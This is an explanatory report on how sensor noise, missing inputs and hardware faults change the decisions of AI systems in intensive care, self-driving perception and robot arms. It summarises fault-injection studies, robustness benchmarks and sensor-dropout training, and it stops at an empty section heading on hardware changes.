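# How sensor noise, missing inputs and hardware or software faults affect AI decisions in safety-critical systems

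## What counts as a fault, and how does it reach an AI decision?

AI systems that raise alarms in hospitals, guide robot arms and brake cars depend on measurements of the outside world and on computing hardware, both of which sometimes go wrong. A lens may get dirty, a blood result may never arrive, or a stray particle may turn a stored 0 into a 1 (a bit flip). Most such events change nothing that matters, but some change a decision, and a few of those changed decisions put a person in danger. Engineers had a vocabulary for faults in computers in general long before modern AI. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on it in 1980, and the usual reference for the terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004).

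This report covers accidental faults, and includes deliberate attacks only where a study covers both. The two can look identical inside the machine. Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer, and a dead cooling fan could well produce the same wrong values. Engineers can estimate how often accidental faults occur, but those estimates are a poor guide to attacks because an attacker picks the worst fault available.

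### From a reading to an action

In intensive care, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, starts with readings from probes and laboratory tests. Software arranges these into features, the fixed list of numbers that the model accepts as input. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 features for every hour of a patient's stay. A classifier, a program trained on past cases to sort new ones into classes, turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or above the decision threshold, the alert fires, and a nurse or doctor responds. A car that brakes for pedestrians goes through much the same steps, from camera pixels to brake pressure.

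A fault can enter anywhere along this path. A probe can slip off a finger. The software that builds the features can attach the wrong time to a reading or lose the reading altogether. A bit flip can alter one of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Somebody can enter the wrong threshold during an update, which Avižienis and colleagues would class as a configuration fault. Even when the decision is right, the message can arrive too late or the brake can stick. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly groups a self-driving car's faults by whether they occur in perception, in planning and decision-making, or in the actuators that carry out commands.

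Whether a fault changes a decision depends on both the size of the disturbance and how close the case is to the decision threshold. Suppose an alert fires when a patient's score reaches 0.30. A missing test result that lowers one patient's score from 0.31 to 0.29 prevents the alert, while a much worse fault that lowers another patient's score from 0.90 to 0.60 does not.

### Fault, error, failure, hazard

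Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, so a bug in a branch of code that never runs can stay dormant for years. Failures include bad timing as well as bad content, so a correct command to brake that arrives half a second late is still a failure.

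Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose dirt on a lens (a fault) causes wrong pixel values (an error), and the pedestrian detector wrongly reports an empty road. That report is a failure of the detector, an external fault for the planning software that relies on it, and so far only an error for the car as a whole. If the planner then maintains the car's speed, the car has failed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design for supervising AI with simpler verified software, applies the 2004 definition in this way, treating misclassifications and missed detections as faults for downstream components.

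The term "hazard" comes from the neighbouring field of system safety. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. For example, following another car too closely is a hazard, but it leads to a crash only if the car in front brakes hard.

Definitions of a fault differ on cases such as fog. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, fog is not a fault because no part of the car is malfunctioning. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the limits of equipment that works as built. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) counts both malfunctions and these limits as faults, because both corrupt what the sensor delivers. This wider definition is more practical for studying how bad inputs affect decisions. But a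 classifier also makes mistakes on clean inputs with every component working, and it would be misleading to blame those on a fault. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates the two in its fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combine into a larger one. It classes a sign classifier's false alarms and missed signs as insufficient performance and lists random hardware failures separately.

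Many errors are masked, meaning that they never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues attribute this to the system's structure and to what the system happens to do. A second sensor or a backup computer may supply the right value, and even a design without planned backups usually has some accidental redundancy. The system may also overwrite the wrong value before using it, or never need it. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the term "fault masking" for deliberate compensation, and warn that it can hide the gradual loss of the backups it depends on. A decision threshold can also mask an error, as it did for the patient whose score fell to 0.60.

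In the opposite case, an error reaches the output without anyone noticing. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts an industry scheme with four outcomes for a hardware fault: the output is unaffected, the hardware detects and repairs the damage, the hardware detects the damage but can't repair it, or silent data corruption occurs. In silent data corruption, the output is wrong and the hardware gives no sign of it.

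*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a system kept running normally while giving wrong answers. A commercial circuit board repeatedly classified ten small photographs in random order while exposed to a proton beam, a stand-in for radiation in space. In one block of 100 predictions, the first 61 were correct. The next 39 were all "bird", though none of the photographs showed a bird. The answers kept arriving at the normal pace, about one every 23 milliseconds. The process kept running, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. A scheduled reload ended the observation, so nobody knows how long the wrong answers would have continued. The board had no protection against radiation, and this was one of only two episodes of wrong output in the campaign, compared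 with seven in which the workload stopped. Still, the episode shows that a monitor which checks whether a system is running can miss that its answers are wrong.

### How long a fault lasts and what it does to the input

Engineers sort faults by persistence. A transient fault, such as a bit flip, appears and then disappears. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping AI training running despite hardware problems, lists cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low operating voltage among the causes. An intermittent fault keeps returning, often because a part is about to break, according to *Fault* (2025), an entry in the European glossary CCAM Taxonomy. A permanent fault, such as a dead pixel, stays until someone repairs it.

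An error can outlast the fault that caused it. A particle crosses a chip in an instant, but the value it changes may stay in memory until something overwrites it. This is one plausible explanation for the 39 birds, although Memon and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. A test that reloads the model after every input would overwrite the changed value, so it cannot reveal an error that lasts across many inputs.

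The effect of a bad reading on a downstream model depends mostly on the form it arrives in. There are five common forms, described here with x(t) as the true value at time t. Except for the frozen frame, the vehicle examples follow the taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| Input | What arrives in place of x(t) | In a vehicle | In a hospital |
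|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | x(t) plus a random amount, new each time | stray points from an ageing lidar detector | an oxygen reading that jumps when the patient moves |
| Biased | x(t) plus a fixed or slowly growing amount | a camera that vibration has shifted | a pressure sensor with a wrong zero point |
| Frozen | x(t₀), the value at the moment of the fault, again and again | the same camera frame on repeat | a monitor stuck on its last value |
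| Delayed | x(t − d), the value from d seconds ago | an outdated list of radar targets | a blood result that arrives hours after the sample |
| Missing | nothing, or a placeholder such as a black image | a crashed sensor driver | a test that nobody ordered |

A black image is easy to spot, but a frozen frame is harder because it looks normal on its own. A slow drift may be worse still. Possenti and colleagues note that the system keeps operating while its sensors agree less and less.

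Data can be missing without any fault. In the intensive-care records that Siddappa and colleagues used, 25 of the 26 laboratory values are absent from more than 90% of patient-hours, and clinicians order tests selectively. The model still has to produce a score every hour, so either it must accept gaps or the software must fill them with estimates (imputation).

### Causing faults on purpose

Real faults are rare, and there is seldom a record of what would have happened without them, so researchers cause faults deliberately. In this method, called fault injection, they choose the type, place and time of a fault, run the system with it, and compare the result with a fault-free run on the same input. Tung and colleagues did this on a simulated graphics chip by holding single points in the circuit at 0 or 1. They counted a run as a hang if it took more than twice the normal time, and as detected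 if the hardware reported an error. Of the remaining runs, they counted any whose memory differed from the fault-free copy as silent corruption. For sensor faults, Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that damage recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity and label every damaged frame. The proton beam is also a form of fault injection, with less control but more realism. The method's weakness is that injected faults may not resemble real ones, in which case the results can be precise without showing how the system responds to real faults. Tools that flip a single bit at a time, as many do, are a likely example, because fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions in Tung and colleagues' simulations involved just one bit.

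### Three levels of damage

The most common measure is an average over many cases, such as accuracy, the share of correct answers. For classifiers that give scores, researchers often prefer AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (a patient with sepsis, say) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it can miss changes in decisions.

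Average accuracy can hide a short run of errors. Memon and colleagues had verified results for 62 blocks of 100 predictions, so the 39 wrong bird predictions lowered average accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points, even though every answer was wrong for nearly a second.

The second level is the individual decision. Here the measure is the number of decision flips, which are cases where applying the threshold to the scores with and without the fault gives different answers. Decisions can flip while AUROC stays exactly the same. For example, a ward has one septic patient, S, with a score of 0.8, and three patients without sepsis, A, B and C, with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. S outscores two of the three, so AUROC is 2/3. If a fault swaps the scores of A and C, S still outscores two of the three and AUROC doesn't change. But if the alert fires at 0.5, A loses an alert and C gains one. With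 several septic patients, a fault could swap scores among them in the same way, and a different septic patient would go without an alert.

This also happens with real patient records. Siddappa and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier repeatedly on data from 40,336 patients, changing only how they filled in missing values. Among eight such methods, 22 of the 28 pairs showed no statistically significant difference in AUROC. But when each classifier flagged the riskiest tenth of patients, the lists for those 22 pairs overlapped by 0.518 to 0.750 (patients on both lists divided by patients on at least one). With lists of equal length, this means roughly one to three of every ten flagged patients differ between the two methods.

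Some of that disagreement may have little to do with the gaps. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of training steps. They counted how often two copies disagreed about a patient at a given threshold. Neural networks and logistic regression (a much simpler statistical model) performed about equally well on average, but the networks' predictions for individuals were far less stable, particularly near the threshold. These predictions changed even though no fault was present. Siddappa and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each filling method, so part of the disagreement they found could have the same cause. A count of flips is hard to interpret without knowing how many would occur anyway.

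The third level is the state of the world, such as how close the car comes or how hard the robot arm presses. Measuring it usually takes a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. Recorded data cannot provide that. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a test is worth the extra trouble. It tested π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one set of simulated trials, the network had no direct data on the arm's position, and the camera on the robot's wrist failed at the start. The robot completed 0.0% of its tasks with a black image and 0.7% with a frozen one, so the two faults are about equally bad when judged by task success. But the contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps in 2.0% of trials with the black image and 30.0% with the frozen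 one. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 21.3% of trials with the black image and 65.3% with the frozen one.

Accuracy can also be a poor measure of danger. A car's detector that misses every vehicle parked behind a crash barrier scores badly, though it may endanger nobody. Missing one pedestrian in a million frames can kill someone but barely lowers average accuracy.

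## How is the damage from noisy or broken sensors measured?

Most tests of sensor faults measure the system's accuracy because this takes only recorded data and a computer, though accuracy may be a poor measure of danger. Researchers usually corrupt clean sensor recordings, a method called fault injection, and measure how much of its accuracy the system keeps. This lets them test the effects of snow without waiting for a snowstorm, and test every system under the same conditions.

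### The standard test

Much of the research on vehicles uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a lidar. It includes the true positions of cars, pedestrians and other objects, so a program can score a detector. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class of object, average precision combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The mAP is the mean of these values over all classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

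The test has four steps:

1. Run the trained system on clean recordings that played no part in its training, and note the score.
2. Apply one corruption, such as fog, to the same recordings at the lowest severity, and run the system again without retraining it.
3. Repeat at each higher severity. Most benchmarks have three or five levels.
4. Divide the average score on damaged data by the clean score.

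Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, call the result a resilience score. With three severity levels, the score for corruption i is

RS_i = (A_i1 + A_i2 + A_i3) / (3 × A_clean)

where A is accuracy. A system that scores 60 on clean data and 54, 45 and 21 on damaged data has a resilience score of 120/180, or 67%. Averaging over all the corruptions, 13 in their case, gives one number for the whole system.

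This method goes back to ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of everyday photographs with added noise, blur and simulated weather. Driving needs more than single photographs, because a car combines several sensors and fog affects its cameras and lidar at once. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists Robo3D and RoboBEV as the counterparts for three-dimensional perception. The experiments below mostly use nuScenes-C, which applies about 20 corruptions to the nuScenes driving dataset, and nuScenes-R, which simulates failed sensors.

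Averaging a detector's scores over several levels of sensor degradation can hide near-total failure at the worst levels. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested BEVFusion-MIT, an established detector that combines cameras and lidar. It scored 66.9 on clean data, then 59.4, 48.8, 28.1, 7.0 and 0.5 at five increasing levels of simulated snow. Its resilience score, which is the average of the five snow scores divided by the clean score, was 43%, but the detector kept 89% of its clean score in the lightest snow and less than 1% in the heaviest.

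Two systems can also keep the same share of their clean accuracy and still differ a good deal in accuracy on damaged data. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) report in *MambaFusion* that their detector and an earlier one, RoboFusion, each kept about 91% of their clean mAP on nuScenes-C. But MambaFusion averaged 68.5 on the damaged data, compared with 63.9 for RoboFusion.

### Equations for common faults

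To simulate a fault, researchers need an equation with at least one number they can increase to make the fault worse. In the table below, x(t) is again the true value, and p is the true position of a point the lidar measured. The equations for noise, bias, drift and stuck values follow the fault-injection software released with *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator* (Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, 2025). The dropout equation, for lidar in fog, rain or snow, comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026).

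| Fault | What the system receives | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | x(t) + ε(t), with ε(t) drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ | larger τ |
| Bias | x(t) + b | larger b |
| Drift | x(t) + r(t − t₀), starting at time t₀ | larger r |
| Stuck value | a constant c | longer duration, or c further from the truth |
| Dropout | each lidar point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd) | larger α |
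| Misalignment | Rp + v, a rotated and shifted copy of p | larger angle in R, longer shift v |

The dropout formula removes a larger share of points at greater distances, so distant objects disappear first. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres remain, but only 37% of those at 50 metres do. Lambertenghi and colleagues also add false points close to the car to imitate laser light bouncing off droplets.

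Even a small misalignment between sensors can cause significant errors. A rotation of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, which could put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a kerb. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which the alignment between cameras and lidar drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees in service. When they rotated the cameras by one degree and shifted them by 10 centimetres, a version of their detector without a correction step fell from 73.2 to 67.9 on the nuScenes detection score (NDS). This score combines mAP with measures of how precisely a detector places and describes objects.

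Real damage often covers only part of an image, so Tao and colleagues attach a mask to every damaged frame, with a value for each pixel from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). They define severity as the average of the mask. Two images with the same severity are not necessarily equally dangerous. For example, mud that completely covers a tenth of the image and a faint haze with a value of 0.1 everywhere both have a severity of 10%, but only the mud can hide a whole pedestrian.

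The measured damage can depend more on the equation used to simulate the noise than on the choice of detector. Lambertenghi and colleagues simulated snow in the same lidar recording with four different equations. Averaged over severity levels, their detector still found 35%, 43%, 89% or 96% of the objects found in the clean data, depending on the equation. A claim that a detector withstands heavy snow therefore means little without the equation used to simulate the snow.

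### Losing the cameras or the lidar

Complete loss of a sensor is easier to define. A camera captures colour and detail but, unlike lidar, gives only indirect evidence of distance. Many detectors convert data from both sensors into a shared bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, and look for objects there.

Zhang and colleagues found that these detectors depend far more on lidar than on cameras. When all six cameras went black, BEVFusion-MIT fell from 66.9 to 56.2 mAP, keeping 84% of its accuracy. When the lidar returned no data, it fell to 0.0. Six other detectors that combine the two sensors, none built or trained to handle a missing one, scored 0.0 or 0.1 without lidar. A separate camera-only detector scored 32.6, so the camera images were still useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way the combined detectors merge their data. Empty lidar features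 make the merged data unlike anything in training, and the later layers can no longer use the camera features in it.

MambaFusion lost much less. Narayanan and colleagues report that it kept 85.2% of its clean mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. Measured by NDS, it kept 87.9% and 79.7%, so the loss of lidar looks considerably milder on that score. They credit this tolerance to training the detector with randomly missing sensors, but they give no results for a version trained with every sensor present, so it is hard to tell how much came from the training and how much from the design.

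A detector can perform worse with a partly working sensor than without that sensor. When the lidar covered only part of its normal field of view, MambaFusion scored 46.0, or 61% of its clean mAP, a smaller share than it kept with no lidar. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate tests. One possible explanation is that training prepared the network for a missing lidar but not for a narrowed field of view. Zhang and colleagues' own detector showed the opposite pattern, scoring 41.1 with a narrowed field of view and 32.8 with no lidar.

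### Training with sensors missing

Sensor-dropout training randomly blanks out a sensor so that the network learns to work with what remains. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors in half of the training samples, cameras alone in a quarter and lidar alone in a quarter. The table compares the mAP of the original BEVFusion-MIT, the same detector with dropout training, and Grace-BEV, their redesigned version, which also uses dropout.

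| Test condition | Original | Dropout only | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Lidar limited to 120 degrees | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 |

Dropout alone raised accuracy by 12.1 points when lidar was lost completely, but lowered it in all the other conditions tested, including the loss of all cameras, which it was supposed to help with.

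Grace-BEV avoids this by keeping a path through the network that doesn't need lidar. One part of the network (A) uses lidar distances to place camera data on the bird's-eye map, and another (B) estimates the distances from the images. A small additional network computes a number α between 0 and 1 from the lidar data, and the detector uses the mixture αA + (1 − α)B. On average, α was 0.81 on clean data and about 0.49 without lidar. The order of training also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained B by itself first, then trained the network to mix and merge, and finally adjusted all the parts together. When they trained all the parts at once, the same design scored 41.6 on clean data and 4.8 without lidar.

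Even so, Grace-BEV scores 32.8 without lidar, almost the same as the 32.6 of the detector designed to use only cameras. The training prevents a total failure, which is a large improvement, but accuracy is still less than half its normal level.

Dropout training also protects mainly against the kinds of sensor loss it simulates. Grace-BEV scored only 5.2 without lidar when Zhang and colleagues had never removed the lidar during training. Hao and colleagues found a similar limit in HIMap, a network that maps lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Dropout training raised the share of accuracy that HIMap kept after a camera crash from 63% to 87%, and slightly improved its accuracy on clean data. But the share it kept fell from 77% to 72% when the camera and lidar were misaligned, and from 76% to 71% in fog. The training had probably prepared the network for missing sensors but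 not for sensors that give wrong data.

### Faults in the training data

Sensor faults can also do harm before a system is in use, by corrupting its training data. Adams and colleagues studied this with public data from a hydraulic test rig, where classifiers use readings from 17 sensors to judge the condition of parts such as the pump and the valve. They added faults to the training data and left the test data clean, as if a company had trained its software on a rig with bad sensors and then installed it on a machine with good ones.

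The classifiers received only the mean and variance of each signal, so a fault matters only if it changes one of these. If a signal has mean μ and variance σ², adding independent noise with mean 0 and variance τ² leaves the mean at μ and raises the variance to σ² + τ². Adding a constant b changes the mean to μ + b and leaves the variance at σ². For example, the readings 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 2/3. With a bias of 2 they become 6, 7 and 8, which have a mean of 7 and the same variance.

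The experiments largely agreed with the algebra. Bias quickly ruined classifiers that used only means and had no effect on those that used only variances. Noise harmed the variance-based classifiers almost immediately, but when the researchers corrupted the least important sensors first, the mean-based ones kept working well until more than ten sensors were noisy. Classifiers that used both features declined more slowly than those that used only the feature vulnerable to the fault. A random forest of 100 decision trees, which decides by vote, also tolerated more faults than a single tree.

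A fault in any one sensor barely changed accuracy, however large the fault. This is probably due in large part to the rig's 17 sensors giving overlapping evidence about the same few parts. A machine with only one sensor for each quantity lacks that overlap.

### Answers without a picture

A system can also keep all of its accuracy because it was hardly using the sensor. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Using their benchmark, DriveBench, they asked the models about driving scenes under 15 types of image corruption, then repeated the questions with a black image.

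One set of questions asked what a nearby object was doing and offered three answers, so guessing would give about 33%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 59.0% right with the image and 59.5% without it, so by the standard measure it retained 101% of its performance with no view of the road. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, fell from 54.5% to 17.5% without the image. Its answers evidently depended on the image, though the same measure makes it look much more fragile than GPT-4o. Because 17.5% is below guessing level, Phi-3 may often have declined to choose, which would be the better response in a car.

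The models had clues besides the images, since each question named the camera and the object's position in the frame, and most traffic goes straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" under every corruption. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers so that such guessing would succeed less often, but they also preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly. That may have favoured questions GPT-4o would have guessed correctly without the image, so its score without images could be somewhat inflated.

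Some models could recognise a bad image but did not mention it unprompted. When the question referred to the corruption, most models' accuracy fell, and GPT-4o's fell by 13 points for crashed cameras. Some replies then stated that the question could not be answered from the image. Lower accuracy is an improvement here if it reflects fewer lucky guesses.

The models in DriveBench are now old. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) put 26,788 yes-or-no questions to six newer or comparable open models and again found that models made confident driving decisions without visual input. The best model answered 78% correctly with images. Average accuracy also hid strong biases in the answers. SmolVLM, for example, was right 86% of the time when the correct answer was no and 44% when it was yes. The instructions required a yes or no, and the researchers excluded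 unclear replies, so the models had little opportunity to report that they lacked visual input. All six models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

Later benchmarks try to assess more than the final answer. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes USB, a benchmark that includes 20 perturbations and grades a model's reasoning as well as its decision. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses another approach, selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer when its evidence is too weak. Any of these tests needs a control run with no image, which takes little effort.

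### Simulated faults and a real car

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated damage to recorded data. Such tests could mislead because a score on recordings may not predict how a car drives, and because simulated mud or rain may not affect the system as real mud or rain does. Lambertenghi and colleagues collected evidence on both problems with a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings.

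Researchers studied two driving systems. In one, a neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used lidar to detect obstacles, and separate software planned a path around them. The researchers first applied 72 corruptions to recorded sensor data and measured the effects. They then corrupted the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h, using only the corruptions their computers could generate fast enough.

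Results on recordings were a mediocre guide to failures on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failures on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. The five worst cases on recordings included none of the five worst on the road for the camera system, and two of them for the lidar system.

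Steering error and missed detections do not always predict whether a drive will fail. A filter that sharpens edges caused very little steering error on recordings, but with the filter at full strength, the car collided after completing 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much steering error, yet the car finished the route. With one type of lidar noise, the detector kept at least 90% of its detections, but the car collided after only 10% of the route. Randomly removing lidar points eliminated up to 35% of the detections but caused no driving failures.

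Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the timing of missed detections explains part of the gap for lidar. Parked cars briefly vanished from the detections, which barely changes an average but can keep the planning software from settling on a path. Chance may explain another part, since most combinations of corruption and severity were run only once, on one street.

Tests with real dirt and weather give more support to simulation, at least for training. The researchers retrained the camera network on a mixture of clean and artificially damaged images. They then drove the full route three times in each of four real conditions: mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one. The artificial damage did not need to look much like the real kind. But the retrained network had also seen about twice as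 many images, and it drove slightly better even in good conditions, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Simulation worked less well as a test in the one case where a direct comparison is possible. The original camera network completed its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, so anyone relying on that test would have approved it for rain. With real raindrops, it failed all three runs after covering between 35% and 61% of the distance. The real runs used a longer route on different days, so the rain may not be the only reason it failed.

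## What do learned robot controllers do when a camera or joint fails?

A simulated robot arm can repeat a task thousands of times while software records every contact. This gives a fuller picture of what happens when a part breaks than a street test, which can show whether a car finishes its route but requires time and a real car for every run. Most of this simulation work concerns vision-language-action models, the family of networks that includes π0.5.

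### From images to movements

A typical model receives two camera images. A scene camera near the workspace shows the arm, the objects and their surroundings, and a wrist camera on the arm shows what is between the fingers. Many models also receive the arm's reported position. In Suh and colleagues' experiments on π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, this report consists of eight numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and two for the fingers.

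The network returns a short series of commands, each specifying how far to move and turn the hand and whether to open or close the gripper. π0.5 completes five commands in a quarter of a second before it receives new images. A separate motor controller turns the commands into joint movements. It measures the joints itself, so the arm can move correctly even when the network receives the wrong arm position.

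The inputs overlap. The scene image and the position report both show where the arm is, and both cameras usually show the object the robot has to pick up.

### Black and frozen images

Suh and colleagues used LIBERO, a public set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They blacked out or froze one camera at the start of an episode and left everything else working. The wrist-camera results given earlier came from a version of π0.5 that doesn't receive position data. The table gives results for the version that does receive position data, as percentages of 150 episodes.

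| Fault | Task completed | Another object moved over 2 cm | Force over 100 newtons for 5 steps or more | Joint above speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

The arm touched things other than its target in 1.4% of time steps when the wrist image was black and in 19.5% when it was frozen.

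The direction of the commands helps to explain this. Suh and colleagues compared the commands with those from fault-free episodes, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. With a frozen wrist image, the median was 1.00 in the first second, so the robot set off normally. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds it was −0.10, meaning that the commands were typically almost at right angles to the fault-free ones. With a black image, the median fell only from 0.99 to 0.74. A frozen image gives the network a plausible but increasingly outdated view, whereas a black image leaves it to rely mostly on the inputs that still work.

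Suh and colleagues also suggest that a black image limits damage because the robot moves less. This fits the scene camera results, where the average movement command was 0.58 with a black image, 0.71 with a frozen one and 0.76 without a fault. The wrist camera results don't fit, because the average was slightly higher with a black image (0.67) than with a frozen one (0.65).

The simulator recorded the largest contact force anywhere, including between parts of the robot itself, so some of these episodes may not have involved the robot pressing on anything else. Suh and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so the exact percentages could change with another training run.

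The effect of a camera failure also depends on when it happens. When the wrist camera failed only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 77.3% of its tasks with a black image and 69.3% with a frozen one, presumably because it needs that camera most before the gripper closes. When the scene camera froze at that stage, success was still only 6.7%.

A black image can also be more dangerous than a frozen one. Without position data, GR00T dropped the object in 42.7% of episodes when the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, compared with 6.7% when the image froze. A frozen image still shows the fingers closed, which may be why the robot dropped the object less often. With position data, the rates were 6.7% for a black image and 4.0% for a frozen one, a difference that could be due to chance.

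Losing one camera can harm a robot controller's performance more than losing two others together, though not for every model. In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed cameras partway through simulated kitchen tasks. They counted only scenes that the same model had completed with all cameras working. When π0.5 lost the wrist camera 30% of the way through a pick-and-place task, it finished 5.9% of these scenes, compared with 23.9% when it lost both of the other cameras instead. For an earlier version of GR00T, the two figures were nearly equal, at 16.3% and 16.5%.

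### Ten trials on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With no fault, π0.5 with position data succeeded in all ten trials. It succeeded in nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with either wrist fault.

The wrist camera was as critical in the real trials as in simulation. The real trials also confirmed that a robot can succeed at its task and still touch something it should not, which happened in two of the nine successes with a black scene image.

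The real arm's results differed from the simulation's in two other ways. A black scene image barely reduced success on the real arm, but had cut it to 23.3% in simulation. Frozen images had driven the joints closer to their limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real arm. It is hard to say why, because the arm, the task and the training data were all different. Ten trials are also very few. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for nine successes out of ten and 24% to 76% for five, so even the apparent advantage of the black scene image over the frozen one could be chance.

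### Fixes with side effects

One remedy is to black out a camera's image during training, much like the sensor-dropout training used for car detectors. Suh and colleagues did this in 20% of training samples. Training with a black scene camera raised π0.5's success under that fault from 22.0% to 94.0%, and training with a black wrist camera raised success under the matching fault from 20.7% to 73.3%. Neither lowered success when there was no fault. The training also helped somewhat with frozen images, raising success from 2.7% to 53.0% for the scene camera and from 0.0% to 30.0% for the wrist camera.

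With the same amount of blackout divided between the two cameras, the model handled black images from either one well, but its success rates with frozen images were only 12.7% and 8.7%. Protecting against blackouts in either camera might therefore reduce protection against frozen images.

Blackout training had mixed effects on safety. When the scene image froze, training with a black scene camera reduced the share of episodes in which π0.5 moved another object from 25.3% to 6.0%. For the version without position data, wrist-blackout training reduced the time that joints spent above their speed limits when the wrist image froze, from 2.93% to 0.39% of steps. But unintended contact rose from 5.91% to 9.98%, and the robot still completed no tasks.

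The second remedy needs no retraining. When an image is completely black or exactly repeats the previous one, software replaces the network's internal representation of it with the average over many normal images. This raised success with a frozen scene camera from 9 to 102 episodes out of 150, and the robot disturbed fewer objects. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes in which the robot moved another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the network may treat the average as a valid view and act on it. When the wrist image went black during a grasp, the replacement reduced the number of successful episodes from 115 to 76.

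Jiang and colleagues trained robot controllers with cameras missing and also gave them predicted images, which the software withdraws once the images seem unreliable. Their version of GR00T completed 42.3% of the pick-and-place scenes after an early loss of the wrist camera, up from 16.3%, and 62.2% after the loss of both other cameras, up from 16.5%. The method did not help π0.5 after an early loss of the wrist camera in these tasks, and its success rate fell from 5.9% to 2.7%. They measured success but not contact, so their results cannot show whether the robots that kept working also bumped into more things.

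### Eleven changes to the hardware

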